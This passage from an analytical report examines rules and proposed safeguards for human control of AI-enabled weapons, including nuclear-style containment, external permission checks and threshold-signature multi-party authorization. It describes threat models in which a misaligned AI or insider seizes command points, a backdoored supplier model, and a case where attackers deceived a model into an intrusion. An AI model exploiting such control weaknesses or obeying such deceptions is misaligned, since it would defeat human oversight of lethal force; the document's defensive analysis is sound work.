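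For nuclear weapons, the two-person rule comes from a Department of Defense manual, and the warning centers compare satellite data with radar data as a matter of practice. Section 1638 does not mention a second person or a second source. The department can change its manual or the centers' practice more easily than Congress can change a statute.

The United States, Britain and France made a broader promise in a 2022 joint paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They pledged to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers warning and intelligence, which section 1638 leaves out. But an officer who reads an AI-generated summary to the president is involved in informing the decision, so the three governments could keep their promise even if no one in the room had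 seen the original data.

President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treats this as the same policy as section 1638, but the leaders' statement was less specific and did not mention validating commands. It was not a treaty, and it gave neither side a way to check the other's compliance. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command that also urges human control, but such resolutions do not bind states.

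### Calls for fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic inspection of how well nuclear systems are protected from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. The United States conducted one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defense act for fiscal 2022. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called on every country with nuclear weapons to conduct new reviews that include AI.

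The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI may undermine three assumptions earlier reviewers could make: that systems behaved largely as designed, that human judgment was central, and that engineers could adequately test a technology. It adds that the people who build the leading models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

A review could determine whether the president's sources are really separate, which the political pledges do not settle. Inspectors could trace each item in a warning briefing back to its sensor and note where AI had filtered, merged or summarized it. But their findings would probably be secret and would have no effect until a government acted on them.

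Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. The United States and China might do this with the Lima statement by promising never to launch on a warning that reached the leader only through AI. Each would still have to trust the other's promise, since neither is likely to open its command centers to inspectors.

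### Directive 3000.09 and its equivalents

The main American rule for conventional weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explains that human judgment requires broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. A commander could therefore satisfy the directive without approving each attack, for example by sending drones into a defined area with a description of the targets. The commander's decision might come hours before the first shot.

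The directive does require several people to agree, but much earlier. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. They judge the design and the testing. Once they have approved a weapon, the directive does not prohibit one officer from deciding alone to use it.

It also applies to weapon systems, a category that does not clearly include software that only recommends targets. This omission is large because the dispute over the Minab school strike is about how people and software chose the target, not how the Tomahawk missiles flew. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, would treat the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update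 the existing definitions.

The directive may soon be revised. On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on September 3, but no new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. In June, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how the department would manage the risks of a rewrite that sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. Congress has reason to ask because the Pentagon can revise a directive without a congressional vote.

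According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Trump's memorandum leaves commanders at every level personally accountable. This makes clear who is to blame after a bad strike, but the experiment with accountable pilots gives little reason to expect accountability to prevent one.

The November 2024 version of Britain's equivalent, Joint Service Publication 936, calls for "appropriate human oversight". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares this with the American wording and NATO's principles, which call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". It finds that Australia has not published an operational standard of its own.

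In a hypothetical scenario published by The Cove, an Australian officer receives an AI-generated target at 2:47 a.m. with a confidence score of 0.94. The officer has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for the legal adviser. An allied intelligence cell has spent 16 hours working out the target's movements, but the officer has never met any of its members.

A strike in this case could satisfy all three formulas, because a person considers the target and authorizes it. The strike involves the officer, two lawyers and an allied intelligence officer who answers a question by radio, but they all depend on one cell's work and one model's output. The Cove suggests that units require a second authority for some AI-recommended strikes, which would be a new rule.

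### Defense acts and bills

The advanced AI provisions of the US defense act for fiscal 2026, now law, mostly require the Pentagon to study the technology. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes the main new body, a committee of top officials who are to examine the military implications of AI that could match human abilities in all areas. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the committee has to meet only once every three months, has no dedicated staff or budget, and must report by January 31, 2027. It may have met only three or four times by then. The act's provisions on assessing AI models and on waivers from the autonomous weapons policy do not add a second approver either.

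The bill for fiscal 2027 would go further. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress had not finished the bill as of early December, so the final text could drop or weaken any of the provisions described below.

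The U.S. Senate committee's plan would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer remove it by itself, and would try to specify what it requires (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central repository would hold records of failures and near misses.

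The Senate plan would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, a firmer rule than section 1638. It would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The House version gives the Pentagon more freedom but may cover more of the process. It would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this extension a "big change".

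The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes a section headed "Derived sourcing requirements for artificial intelligence outputs", which might help approvers find independent information. If this section makes AI products identify their sources, an officer who received a report like the one about the Chinese ship could go back to the intercepts and the manifest, but identifying the sources would not by itself require the officer to check them.

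Individual senators introduced their own bills in June, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic drew attention to the issue. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is the most detailed on command. Three officials would jointly verify a weapon before development and again before fielding, much as they do now. In battle, one "designated commander" would have "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". That commander would have to carry out an "independent review" before a system attacked targets outside its authorization, but the bill doesn't require the review to use evidence from outside the system.

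Two provisions of Schiff's bill come close to addressing automation bias. One would require a system to inform operators in near-real time about the quality and sufficiency of its data, which might have alerted them to an old photograph of a school. The other says testers "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation. It would be much stronger if it said "shall". The bill also exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the three officials' review if they cannot operate autonomously. Testing whether human approval works matters most for these weapons, because approval is their main safeguard.

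U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, is better on this point because it covers software that merges intelligence or recommends targets for lethal operations. One senior official would have to approve each such application in writing, after testing and legal review. The Pentagon would normally notify Congress 15 days before first use and identify the people accountable for decisions. However, the official would approve the software only once and would not approve the strikes that follow. Liang says the bill bans AI from nuclear targeting, but its oversight section lists nuclear targeting among the uses an official may approve.

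In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong limits in the final act.

### Two people for a face match

European civilian law has a two-person rule for AI. Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers systems that remotely identify people by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it.

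The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not require anyone to confirm a match made by a military drone, even where a civilian operator would need two people to confirm the match before acting on it.

| Rule | Status | Human act | More than one person | Independent information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 | Law | To carry out the president's decision | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
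| US, British and French pledge | Political promise | To inform and carry out the decision | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Biden–Xi statement | Political statement | To decide on nuclear use | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Directive 3000.09 | Rewrite ordered | "Appropriate" judgment | To approve the weapon, not the strike | Not required |
| JSP 936 | Policy, 2024 version | "Appropriate" oversight | No known rule for strikes | No known rule |
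| Schiff's bill | Introduced | Control by one commander | To approve the weapon, not the strike | Not required |
| Gillibrand's bill | Introduced | Written approval of the application | One official is enough | Not required |
| Article 14(5) | Law, with military systems exempt | Confirmation of each match | Two people | Separate checks, but not separate sources |

Even Article 14(5) only partly ensures that the two people checking have independent information, because they may check separately but look at the same blurred image.

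Legislators have a good reason not to copy the European rule for every weapon, since a ship under missile attack can't wait for two people to confer. Schiff's bill already exempts supervised systems that defend people against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from its advance review. Lawmakers could draw a similar line and require a second approver for strikes that planners have hours or days to consider.

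Requiring approvers to have independent information would be harder, because to enforce the rule an inspector would need a record of what each approver opened and whether it had passed through the AI that proposed the target. The Senate committee's bill and Schiff's would both make systems record their target selection data, and Schiff's would also make them record the operators' actions. Much of the record an inspector needs might therefore exist, but neither bill would require the approvers to look at anything different.

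## Which nuclear safeguards have been proposed for conventional AI-enabled forces?

Several writers want to fill the gaps in these rules with safeguards modeled on nuclear practice. Torges, who has made the broadest proposal, worries that obedient machines would carry out a corrupted order that human subordinates might refuse. A hacker, a coup plotter or a misaligned AI system (one with aims its makers did not intend) would then need to capture only a few points to control the force.

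A military could avoid the danger by keeping people at every level. Torges expects strong pressure against this, because machines do not tire and a state whose rival has automated may feel forced to follow. The article therefore takes three kinds of safeguard from nuclear practice:

- Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. It requires cryptographic authentication and well-protected systems for passing on the commander's authority.
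- Containment limits how much of the force any one point can reach, so that a captured point causes a partial catastrophe instead of a total one. It also means avoiding a weakness that every part of the force shares.
- Soundness of command is a check on the orders themselves. Either more than one party must agree before anyone can commit the force, or machines further down refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality.

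Authentication stops a hacker who forges orders, but an insider with a lawful key or a misaligned lead machine with its own key can still pass the check. Containment limits the harm either can do from a position below the top commander. Only soundness of command addresses a genuine order that the top commander should never have given.

### Containment

Below the level of the president, nuclear forces already limit how many weapons one code can unlock. Small batches of weapons share a code, and a selective unlock code opens only certain missiles. A drone force could similarly have each drone accept orders only from the lead machine of its own group.

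Suppose a force has 10,000 drones, any 4,000 of which would be enough to seize the capital, and an attacker has a 10% chance of capturing any one of the machines that direct them. If a single machine directs the whole force, the attacker has a 10% chance of controlling enough drones to seize the capital. If twenty machines direct 500 drones each, the attacker has to capture at least eight machines, and the chance of that is about 0.04% if each attempt succeeds or fails independently. But the chance of losing at least one group rises to 88%, and 500 hijacked drones could still kill many people.

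The benefit also depends heavily on the machines being different. If there is a 1% chance that one flaw compromises all twenty, the overall risk rises from 0.04% to about 1%, and dividing the force into more groups barely lowers it. A force whose lead machines all run the same software has a version of the "algorithmic monoculture" that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat fear among commanders.

Someone could bypass containment in two less obvious ways. Groups lose drones in battle, so somebody must be able to move drones between groups, and that person could gather the whole force into one group. Anyone who can install software on every drone could also control them all without issuing an order. A military could send each update to a few groups first and watch them for several weeks, but this would be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's demand to adopt new models within 30 days of release.

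Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, recommended that governments buy military AI from several providers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Judging by the studies of language models, buying from several providers would do little to prevent errors that the providers' models share. It would help more if someone at one company hid a backdoor in its product, because that person would control only the part of the force that used it.

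### Which safeguards would commanders accept?

Torges expects commanders to want integrity of command and containment, because both protect the commanders' control from hackers and misaligned machines. Soundness of command often meets resistance because it constrains the commander, who typically has to agree to it.

The history of PALs suggests that even the first two could be unpopular. PALs protected the president's control of the weapons, yet the armed services were wary of them, and the Navy resisted them for decades. A safeguard that helps the person at the top can slow down the lower-ranking officers who have to make it work and give them less flexibility. Field commanders who want to mass drones from several groups within an hour may be similarly wary of containment.

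Leaders' attitudes to containment would also depend on whether its limits applied to them. A president gains from a rule that no colonel may direct more than 500 drones. If the rule barred everyone, including the president, from directing enough drones for a coup, presidents would presumably resist it as much as a requirement for a second signature.

### A permission check outside the model

Burak Oktenli, in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, proposes a safeguard for individual machines. He objects that Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment without supplying a mechanism to guarantee it. If a machine finishes an action before its supervisor can intervene, the supervisor had formal authority over the action but no way to use it.

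Oktenli would put the decision about whether an action is authorized outside the AI model, preferably in hardware that the AI does not control. He cites a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025, in which state-linked attackers convinced a model that it was running an authorized defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of breaking into roughly thirty organizations. This kind of deception would not work on a separate check, just as it would not work on a PAL but could work on the pilot of a loaded aircraft.

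The check would also treat actions differently according to what is at stake. Suppose a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, detects a rocket launcher beside a power station. The check allows the munition to move closer for a better image because that is reversible, but it holds an attack and asks the operator for approval. If no approval arrives within a fixed time, perhaps 60 seconds, the munition abandons the attack. The system also consults a human if its inputs become less trustworthy or if the proposed action doesn't match its own assessment.

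This default to inaction closely resembles nuclear practice, in which a missile crew without the unlock code cannot launch.

Oktenli also warns that hundreds of steps that each look harmless can add up to harm, and the design seems weakest against this problem. A check that sorts actions by their targets might let each of 300 drones move to a new position, even if together they surrounded a city. To catch this, the check would need to keep a running total, for example of how many drones were approaching one place.

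The check also requires accurate information about the target. If that information comes from the AI that proposed the strike, and the AI has labeled a school as a warehouse, the check will apply only the protections for a warehouse. A separately maintained map of protected sites would be safer, provided somebody keeps it current, which nobody did for the database used in the Minab strike.

### Minimum review times

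In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Operational commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover time-critical defensive systems.

Five seconds may be enough to stop an obvious mistake, such as an attack on the operator's own vehicle, but it is hardly enough for a review. People took longer than that to search a single image in Cymek's experiment, and an Israeli officer reported spending about four times as long on each of Lavender's targets. At five seconds each, one officer could lawfully approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes.

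The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes approving a thousand recommendations in a day as rubber-stamping. It contrasts this with Stanislav Petrov, who had one alarm to assess and time to doubt it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has a better argument for the rule, which is that systems would wait for a person by default. A system that fires without waiting would need an exception for its particular mission.

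A much longer minimum review time would require relatively few people. Kane and Chaudhry report roughly 1,000 targets for the first day of the war with Iran. If two officers each spent ten minutes on every target, the reviews would take about 333 hours, or 42 officers working eight-hour shifts. At 5,000 targets a day, they would take 208 officers. A military that can run such a campaign can probably find that many, though training them to interpret the evidence would be harder. Delay is a more serious problem, because a mobile launcher may drive away within ten minutes.

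A timer also doesn't remove the reasons officers rush. An officer judged by the number of strikes may still press the button as soon as the timer runs out. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue that military oversight meets the requirement for a human in name, but that incentives, automation bias, opaque systems and political pressure undermine it in practice.

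### Models that can only advise

Another proposal, from Wei and Shu's *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026), would let AI models analyze and recommend but never act. Wei and Shu worry mainly that suppliers could influence a military by changing, restricting or withdrawing a model. Their example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

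In one proposed design, commercial models produce options and assessments in a standard format that no weapon can execute as a command. State-owned software assigns the tasks, applies the state's rules to the results and sends important cases to people for approval. It also logs which model and version produced each result. Because the format is standard, the military can replace a model or return to an earlier version.

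Wei and Shu make a conceptual argument and report no experiment. Barring a model from acting would prevent it from firing a weapon by mistake, but it would not protect people from bad advice. The chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's cargo could only give advice, and aircraft still took off. Replaceability might help more over a long campaign, because if a model kept repeating one mistake, the military could withdraw it everywhere without rebuilding the rest of the system.

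Withdrawing a model creates a form of the always/never dilemma. Wei and Shu accept that a system that shuts down when its model is unavailable may be safer than one that keeps running unchecked, but they call such a system "strategically brittle" if no replacement is ready.

Wei and Shu's design also conflicts with part of Torges's. They want the state to control when a model refuses a task, while Torges counts narrow refusals as a check on a rogue commander. If that commander's staff can edit the list of refusals, the check disappears. Every recommendation must also pass through the state-owned software, so the software needs containment at least as much as the models do.

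### Approval that comes too late

Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the National Defense University, reject human approval of the final strike as the main safeguard. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), they argue that by the time a human receives the request for approval, algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving only a narrow set of options. Requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive.

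They would instead build the commander's intent into the software before the operation, as limits and priorities that shape every automated decision. They describe this with an idea from signal processing, which amounts to:

S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

Here A is the machine's activity, and f is how quickly each part of it changes. Objectives and policy change slowly, while reactions to local events change fast. The weighting W strengthens or weakens each part, and S is the resulting behavior. A commander worried about escalation could give fast reactions a low weight near a border.

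The formula is more a metaphor than a design engineers could test. Annett and Giordano do not explain how to measure the frequency of a commander's intent, and they report no trial. Limits written in advance also can't cover every situation, and software may follow them literally in cases where a sensible officer would not.

Their criticism of late approval is much better supported. In the ship and school cases, the error arose well before the last decision. Nuclear practice has a similar weakness, since the president chooses from attack options that planners wrote beforehand. But planners can review those options long before anyone needs them, whereas an AI system may produce its options minutes before somebody has to choose.

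Other proposals would apply when the military buys the software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want acquisition standards for reliability and for how easily people can monitor a system. Americans for Responsible Innovation would require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, with documentation on the training data, known failures and suitable uses. The group argues that the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service.

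Certification would expose some bad designs, but it could not come close to the one-in-a-billion standard for accidental detonation of a warhead. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would perform poorly over Russia or Germany. A test result is therefore a poor guide to performance on a battlefield unlike the test range, and an enemy will try to create conditions that the tests did not cover.

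### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Unlike nuclear forces, conventional forces fire often, lose equipment to the enemy and give quite junior officers authority to use weapons. These differences weaken some nuclear safeguards more than others.

| Safeguard | Difficulty in conventional war | Where it still works |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated orders | Jamming, captured keys and many lawful senders | Most orders, if each key has narrow powers and expires soon |
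| Containment | Units have to regroup and mass quickly | Most forces, if the groups do not share one weakness |
| Unlock codes withheld until release | Units need their weapons at once and may be out of contact | Weapons in storage or held in reserve |
| Default to inaction | An enemy can trigger it by jamming | Planned attacks, but not urgent defense |
| Consent of two people | Thousands of decisions, some within seconds | Large decisions, and strikes that can wait |

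Jamming is the hardest test for Oktenli's mechanism. In *The vulnerability of autonomous warfare systems* (2026), Oktenli points out that operations depend on links, signals and position fixes that an enemy has every incentive to deny. A default to inaction rewards the enemy for doing so. If jamming blocked approval of 60 attacks, for example, the default might prevent three strikes on the wrong target but also 57 on the right one. A commander might accept this on a quiet front but would be tempted to switch the mechanism off during a retreat.

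Americans for Responsible Innovation considers lost communications the strongest practical case for autonomy, but also a case in which no human can step in to prevent an error. Defaulting to inaction does not solve this problem for every weapon. An attack drone that aborts its attack usually leaves things as they were, but if an air defense gun holds fire, the missile gets through, so defensive weapons need advance authority to fire.

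Judging whether an order is genuine is more complicated in conventional forces than in nuclear ones because authority is delegated. Only the president can order an American nuclear strike, but a lieutenant may lawfully call for artillery fire. The receiver of a conventional order must therefore check both who the sender is and whether the sender may order that action in that place.

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that the US military will hand over enough control for Torges's worst case to arise. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the entire internet and the power grid. Most of today's "AI-enabled" drones have human pilots, and people have to launch them. The military is also slow to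 change, having used 8-inch floppy disks in nuclear command systems until 2019.

This is good evidence against a sudden seizure of the whole American military, but weaker evidence against a coup, because an insider would start with lawful access and might need only a few thousand drones near the capital. Steckler also thinks that poorly controlled military AI is already dangerous, and that many remedies for the nearer risks would also reduce the remote ones. Slow change could be a reason to start early, since PALs took decades to spread through an existing arsenal.

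A rule that requires a second party's consent only for large decisions has to define "large". If the rule applies to each order that commits more than 500 drones, a commander acting alone can send 4,000 by giving ten orders for 400 each. The limit would have to apply to the total number of drones under that commander's orders at any one time.

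## How would multi-party authorization of an AI-enabled force work?

A limit on how many drones one commander may send has to come with a way to exceed it, and the obvious way is to get other people's approval. Multi-party authorization generalizes the dual key by requiring consent from any k of n designated parties. With cryptography, the drones can enforce this themselves by rejecting any order that lacks enough approvals.

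### Splitting a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme instead encodes a secret in a curve and gives each person one point on it, so that any six points are enough to recover the secret.

Suppose the code that unlocks a group of drones is 7, and headquarters wants any two of three officers to be able to recover it. Headquarters picks a random number, 3, and uses the line

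f(x) = 7 + 3x

keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Officer 1 receives f(1), which is 10. Officer 2 receives f(2), which is 13 and leaves 2. Officer 3 receives f(3), which is 16 and leaves 5.

Any two officers can recover the code because two points determine a line. Officers 1 and 2 subtract their shares and get 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11, so the line rises by 3 at each step. One step back from 10 is 7, the code. Officers 2 and 3 also find a rise of 3, and two steps back from 2 is −4, which again equals 7. Officers 1 and 3 get −5, which equals 6, over two steps, so they also find a rise of 3 per step and the same line.

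One officer alone can't learn anything about the code. Officer 1 knows only that the line passes through 10 at the first step. If the code were 0, the rise would be 10, and if it were 1, the rise would be 9. Each of the eleven possible codes fits exactly one line, and all are equally likely, so more computing power doesn't help. Real systems replace 11 with a very large prime number, which makes guessing impractical. To require three officers instead of two, headquarters uses a parabola instead of a line.

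Headquarters can replace the shares and keep the same code by drawing a new line through the same 7. If an enemy stole one share last month and steals a new one today, the two points lie on different lines and don't reveal the code. Shamir also shows how to give senior people extra shares. In his example, three ordinary executives can sign a company's check together, but the president holds three shares and can sign alone. A military that copied this would let its top commander act alone, which dividing the code was meant to prevent.

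Shares can also go to people of different ranks. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a rule under which two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals could arm a weapon if the prime minister were killed. It warns that succession can defeat such rules, because a deputy who inherits a dead commander's share may then hold two.

### Signing without assembling the key

To use a shared secret, somebody has to bring the shares together. Shamir's check-signing machine builds a temporary copy of the company's key and then destroys it. A temporary copy is a small risk for a code that unlocks one weapon once. But a drone force would use its key all day, and malicious software on the machine that assembles the key would have to copy it only once. Whoever stole the key could then sign orders without any of the keyholders.

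Threshold signatures remove this weak point. The key stays split even during the calculation, as NIST's *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography*, a project page of the US standards institute, explains. The same small numbers show how. For officers 1 and 2, twice the first share minus the second gives the key, since 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which leaves 7. Nobody ever does that sum. Instead:

1. Each officer's device picks a secret random number, say 5 and 9, and publishes a disguised version of it.
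2. The devices combine the order and the disguised numbers into a single number, say 4.
3. Officer 1's device calculates 5 + 4 × 2 × 10 = 85, which leaves 8. Officer 2's device calculates 9 − 4 × 2 = 1.
4. A coordinating computer adds the two results and gets 9.

A device that held the whole key would have reached the same answer. Its random number would be 5 + 9 = 14, which leaves 3 when divided by 11, and its result would be 3 + 4 × 7 = 31, which leaves 9. Without the random numbers, anyone who saw a device's result could work out its share. For the same reason, a device must never use a random number twice.

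*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a protocol that would let a required number of officers jointly produce one signature on an order. A drone checks that signature exactly as it would check a single commander's, so the drones need no new software and the message doesn't get longer. But the signature doesn't reveal which officers approved, so headquarters has to keep its own record. Any officer the coordinator has chosen to sign can also block that attempt by refusing or by sending a faulty result, and the coordinator then has to start again with somebody else.

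Each device must also show its officer the order and wait for a decision. If the devices automatically sign whatever the coordinator sends, whoever controls the coordinator can command the force alone, even under a three-of-five scheme.

A large quantum computer could break FROST. NIST is collecting threshold schemes, including some that should resist quantum attacks. By late October 2026 it had 60 preliminary proposals but no confirmed deadline for the full submissions, so a military that wants a settled, quantum-resistant standard will have to wait.

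The calculations are fast. *A Shoup-Aligned Post-Finalization Single-Round Threshold Schnorr Prototype for UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a scheme in which 51 of 100 drones must sign. Computing a signature took about 8 milliseconds, and sending the messages took about 1.7 seconds over a simulated satellite link, but the prototype first needed 58 seconds to prepare for 34 signatures. The simulation did not cover jamming or captured drones.

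Creating the key takes even longer if no single party may ever know all of it. *Securely Scaling Autonomy* (Rochford, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which 100 members needed more than 31 seconds to create a key together, nearly 200 times as long as when one trusted party handed out the shares. A force can create the key before a mission, so the delay matters little unless drones join or leave in flight.

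In both papers, the drones hold the shares. Rochford and colleagues tested thresholds of one-third and two-thirds of the group. They suggest the lower one when jamming or losses put many drones out of reach, and the higher one for decisions that risk lives. Dividing the shares among drones protects well against the capture of one drone, but it adds no judgment about whether to attack. If 51 drones run the same software, they will probably all approve the same mistaken strike, so people should hold the shares for decisions to use force.

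### How many keyholders?

Suppose each keyholder has a 5% chance of being compromised, meaning that an enemy or plotter controls the person or their device, and a 10% chance of being unreachable. If these events are independent, the schemes compare as follows.

| Consent required | Chance of a wrongful release | Chance of blocking a valid order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 19% |
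| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.27% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |
| 2 of 12 | 12% | Almost 0% |

A three-of-five rule is more secure and more reliable than a dual key, which needs both of its two keyholders. An attacker has to compromise three people instead of two, and the force can still act if it loses contact with two people. But three-of-five requires three more trained keyholders and three more devices to protect.

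A long list of keyholders with a low threshold is dangerous. If any two of twelve officers can authorize a release, a wrongful one is more than twice as likely as with a single officer, because any compromised pair is enough. But a force that expects heavy losses may want many keyholders. *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, from Simmons's work on this problem at Sandia in the 1980s, uses the example of a missile battery with twelve officers. Any two of them should be able to launch if an enemy destroyed the battery's headquarters, but in normal times not even all twelve together should be able to.

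Simmons proposed handing out the shares in calm times, by courier if necessary, but making them useless until the superior commander sent one more piece of information. A simple version splits the launch code into two numbers that must be added together. The twelve officers hold shares of the first number, and headquarters keeps the second. In a crisis, headquarters only has to send one short number over a congested radio link. When the alert ends, the missiles switch to a new code, so the number headquarters sent no longer works. The battery can also send back a value that proves it has stood down. A drone force could use the same method to let forward commanders take over if headquarters disappeared.

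The figures in the table are optimistic in two ways. First, they leave out the possibility that compromised keyholders refuse valid orders. If all compromised keyholders did so, two-of-two would block 27% of valid orders and three-of-five would block 2.4%. Second, they assume that keyholders fail independently. If there is a 2% chance that jamming cuts off all five keyholders together, three-of-five blocks 2.8% of valid orders instead of 0.86%. Keyholders misled by the same source can also all approve the same bad order, however high the threshold.

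When any three of five officers can approve an order, the three may also all come from the same office. To prevent this, a military could require approval from two of three operations officers and one of two reviewers from a separate organization. With the same assumptions, the chance of a wrongful release is 0.07%, and the scheme blocks 3.8% of valid orders. Simmons considered a similar case for treaties, in which each country needs its own team because neither country's officers may stand in for the other's.

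### Thor and Bosnia

From 1959 to 1963, Britain and the United States shared control of 60 Thor nuclear missiles at bases in eastern England. Under a 1958 agreement, the two governments had to decide on a launch together. A British officer's key launched the missile, and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so either country could prevent a nuclear strike.

The dual key suited the Thor missile because the two governments would have had to make only one enormous decision. The missile also took about 15 minutes to prepare, so a second key added little delay. The Thor years are good evidence that two allies can share a veto in peacetime. But nobody ever turned the keys for a real launch, so we have no evidence of how the allies would have used that veto under attack.

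The dual key in Bosnia faced a much harder test. From 1993, NATO aircraft could attack in support of United Nations peacekeepers only if both organizations agreed. The peacekeepers' first request for close air support, in March 1994, failed because approval took too long.

On July 6, 1995, Bosnian Serb forces attacked Srebrenica, a UN-declared safe area protected by a Dutch battalion. Over the next few days the battalion asked for air support several times, and senior UN officers discouraged or refused the requests. On the evening of July 10, the UN force commander, General Bernard Janvier, again held back. The next morning, NATO aircraft circled for hours while the Dutch waited for strikes they believed the UN had already approved. The aircraft had to return to Italy to refuel. Approval came shortly after noon, and the first bombs fell at about 2:40 p.m. The Serbs then threatened to kill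 Dutch soldiers they were holding, and the air support stopped. The town fell that day, and Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

The UN secretary-general's inquiry, published in 1999, found that close air support was clearly justified, even on the narrowest reading of the UN's mandate. It described UN leaders as deeply reluctant to use air power. They feared that the Serbs would retaliate against peacekeepers, that the UN would seem to have joined the war, and that they couldn't stop the bombing once it began. They also misjudged what the Serbs intended. A 2002 inquiry commissioned by the Dutch government also described extreme caution about air power after Serb forces took hundreds of peacekeepers hostage in May 1995.

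Both accounts therefore put much of the blame on the people who held the UN's key and the policy they followed. The procedure made that reluctance decisive, because NATO could not strike without the UN's consent. In practice, the procedure also had more than two steps. A request from Srebrenica had to pass through UN headquarters in Tuzla, Sarajevo and Zagreb, then the UN's civilian representative, and then NATO. If each of five such steps lets through 90% of valid requests, the chain blocks 41% of them (see the five-of-five row in the table).

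Another weakness is that an enemy can intimidate the people who hold a key instead of stealing it. With the hostages, the Serbs could frighten those who held the UN's key into not using it. A party that holds a veto should preferably not have its own people within the enemy's reach.

Within weeks of the massacre, the UN moved its key from its civilian representative to its military commanders. On August 30, after a mortar attack on a market in Sarajevo, both organizations approved a large air campaign. The dual key remained in place, but by then the organizations had agreed on what would trigger a strike and who would decide.

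### What to lock

For a drone force, designers first have to choose what the keyholders' approval unlocks.

A lock on the weapon works much like a permissive action link (PAL) and suits munitions in storage. But once the keyholders have opened it, the lock does not control where the drone goes or what it attacks.

A narrower form of authorization covers a single mission. The keyholders sign an order that lists the drones, the permitted targets and the start and end times, and the drones reject anything else. This gives the keyholders much more control, but someone has to write the limits well. An order that lists the permitted targets only as "military vehicles", for example, leaves most of the judgment to the software.

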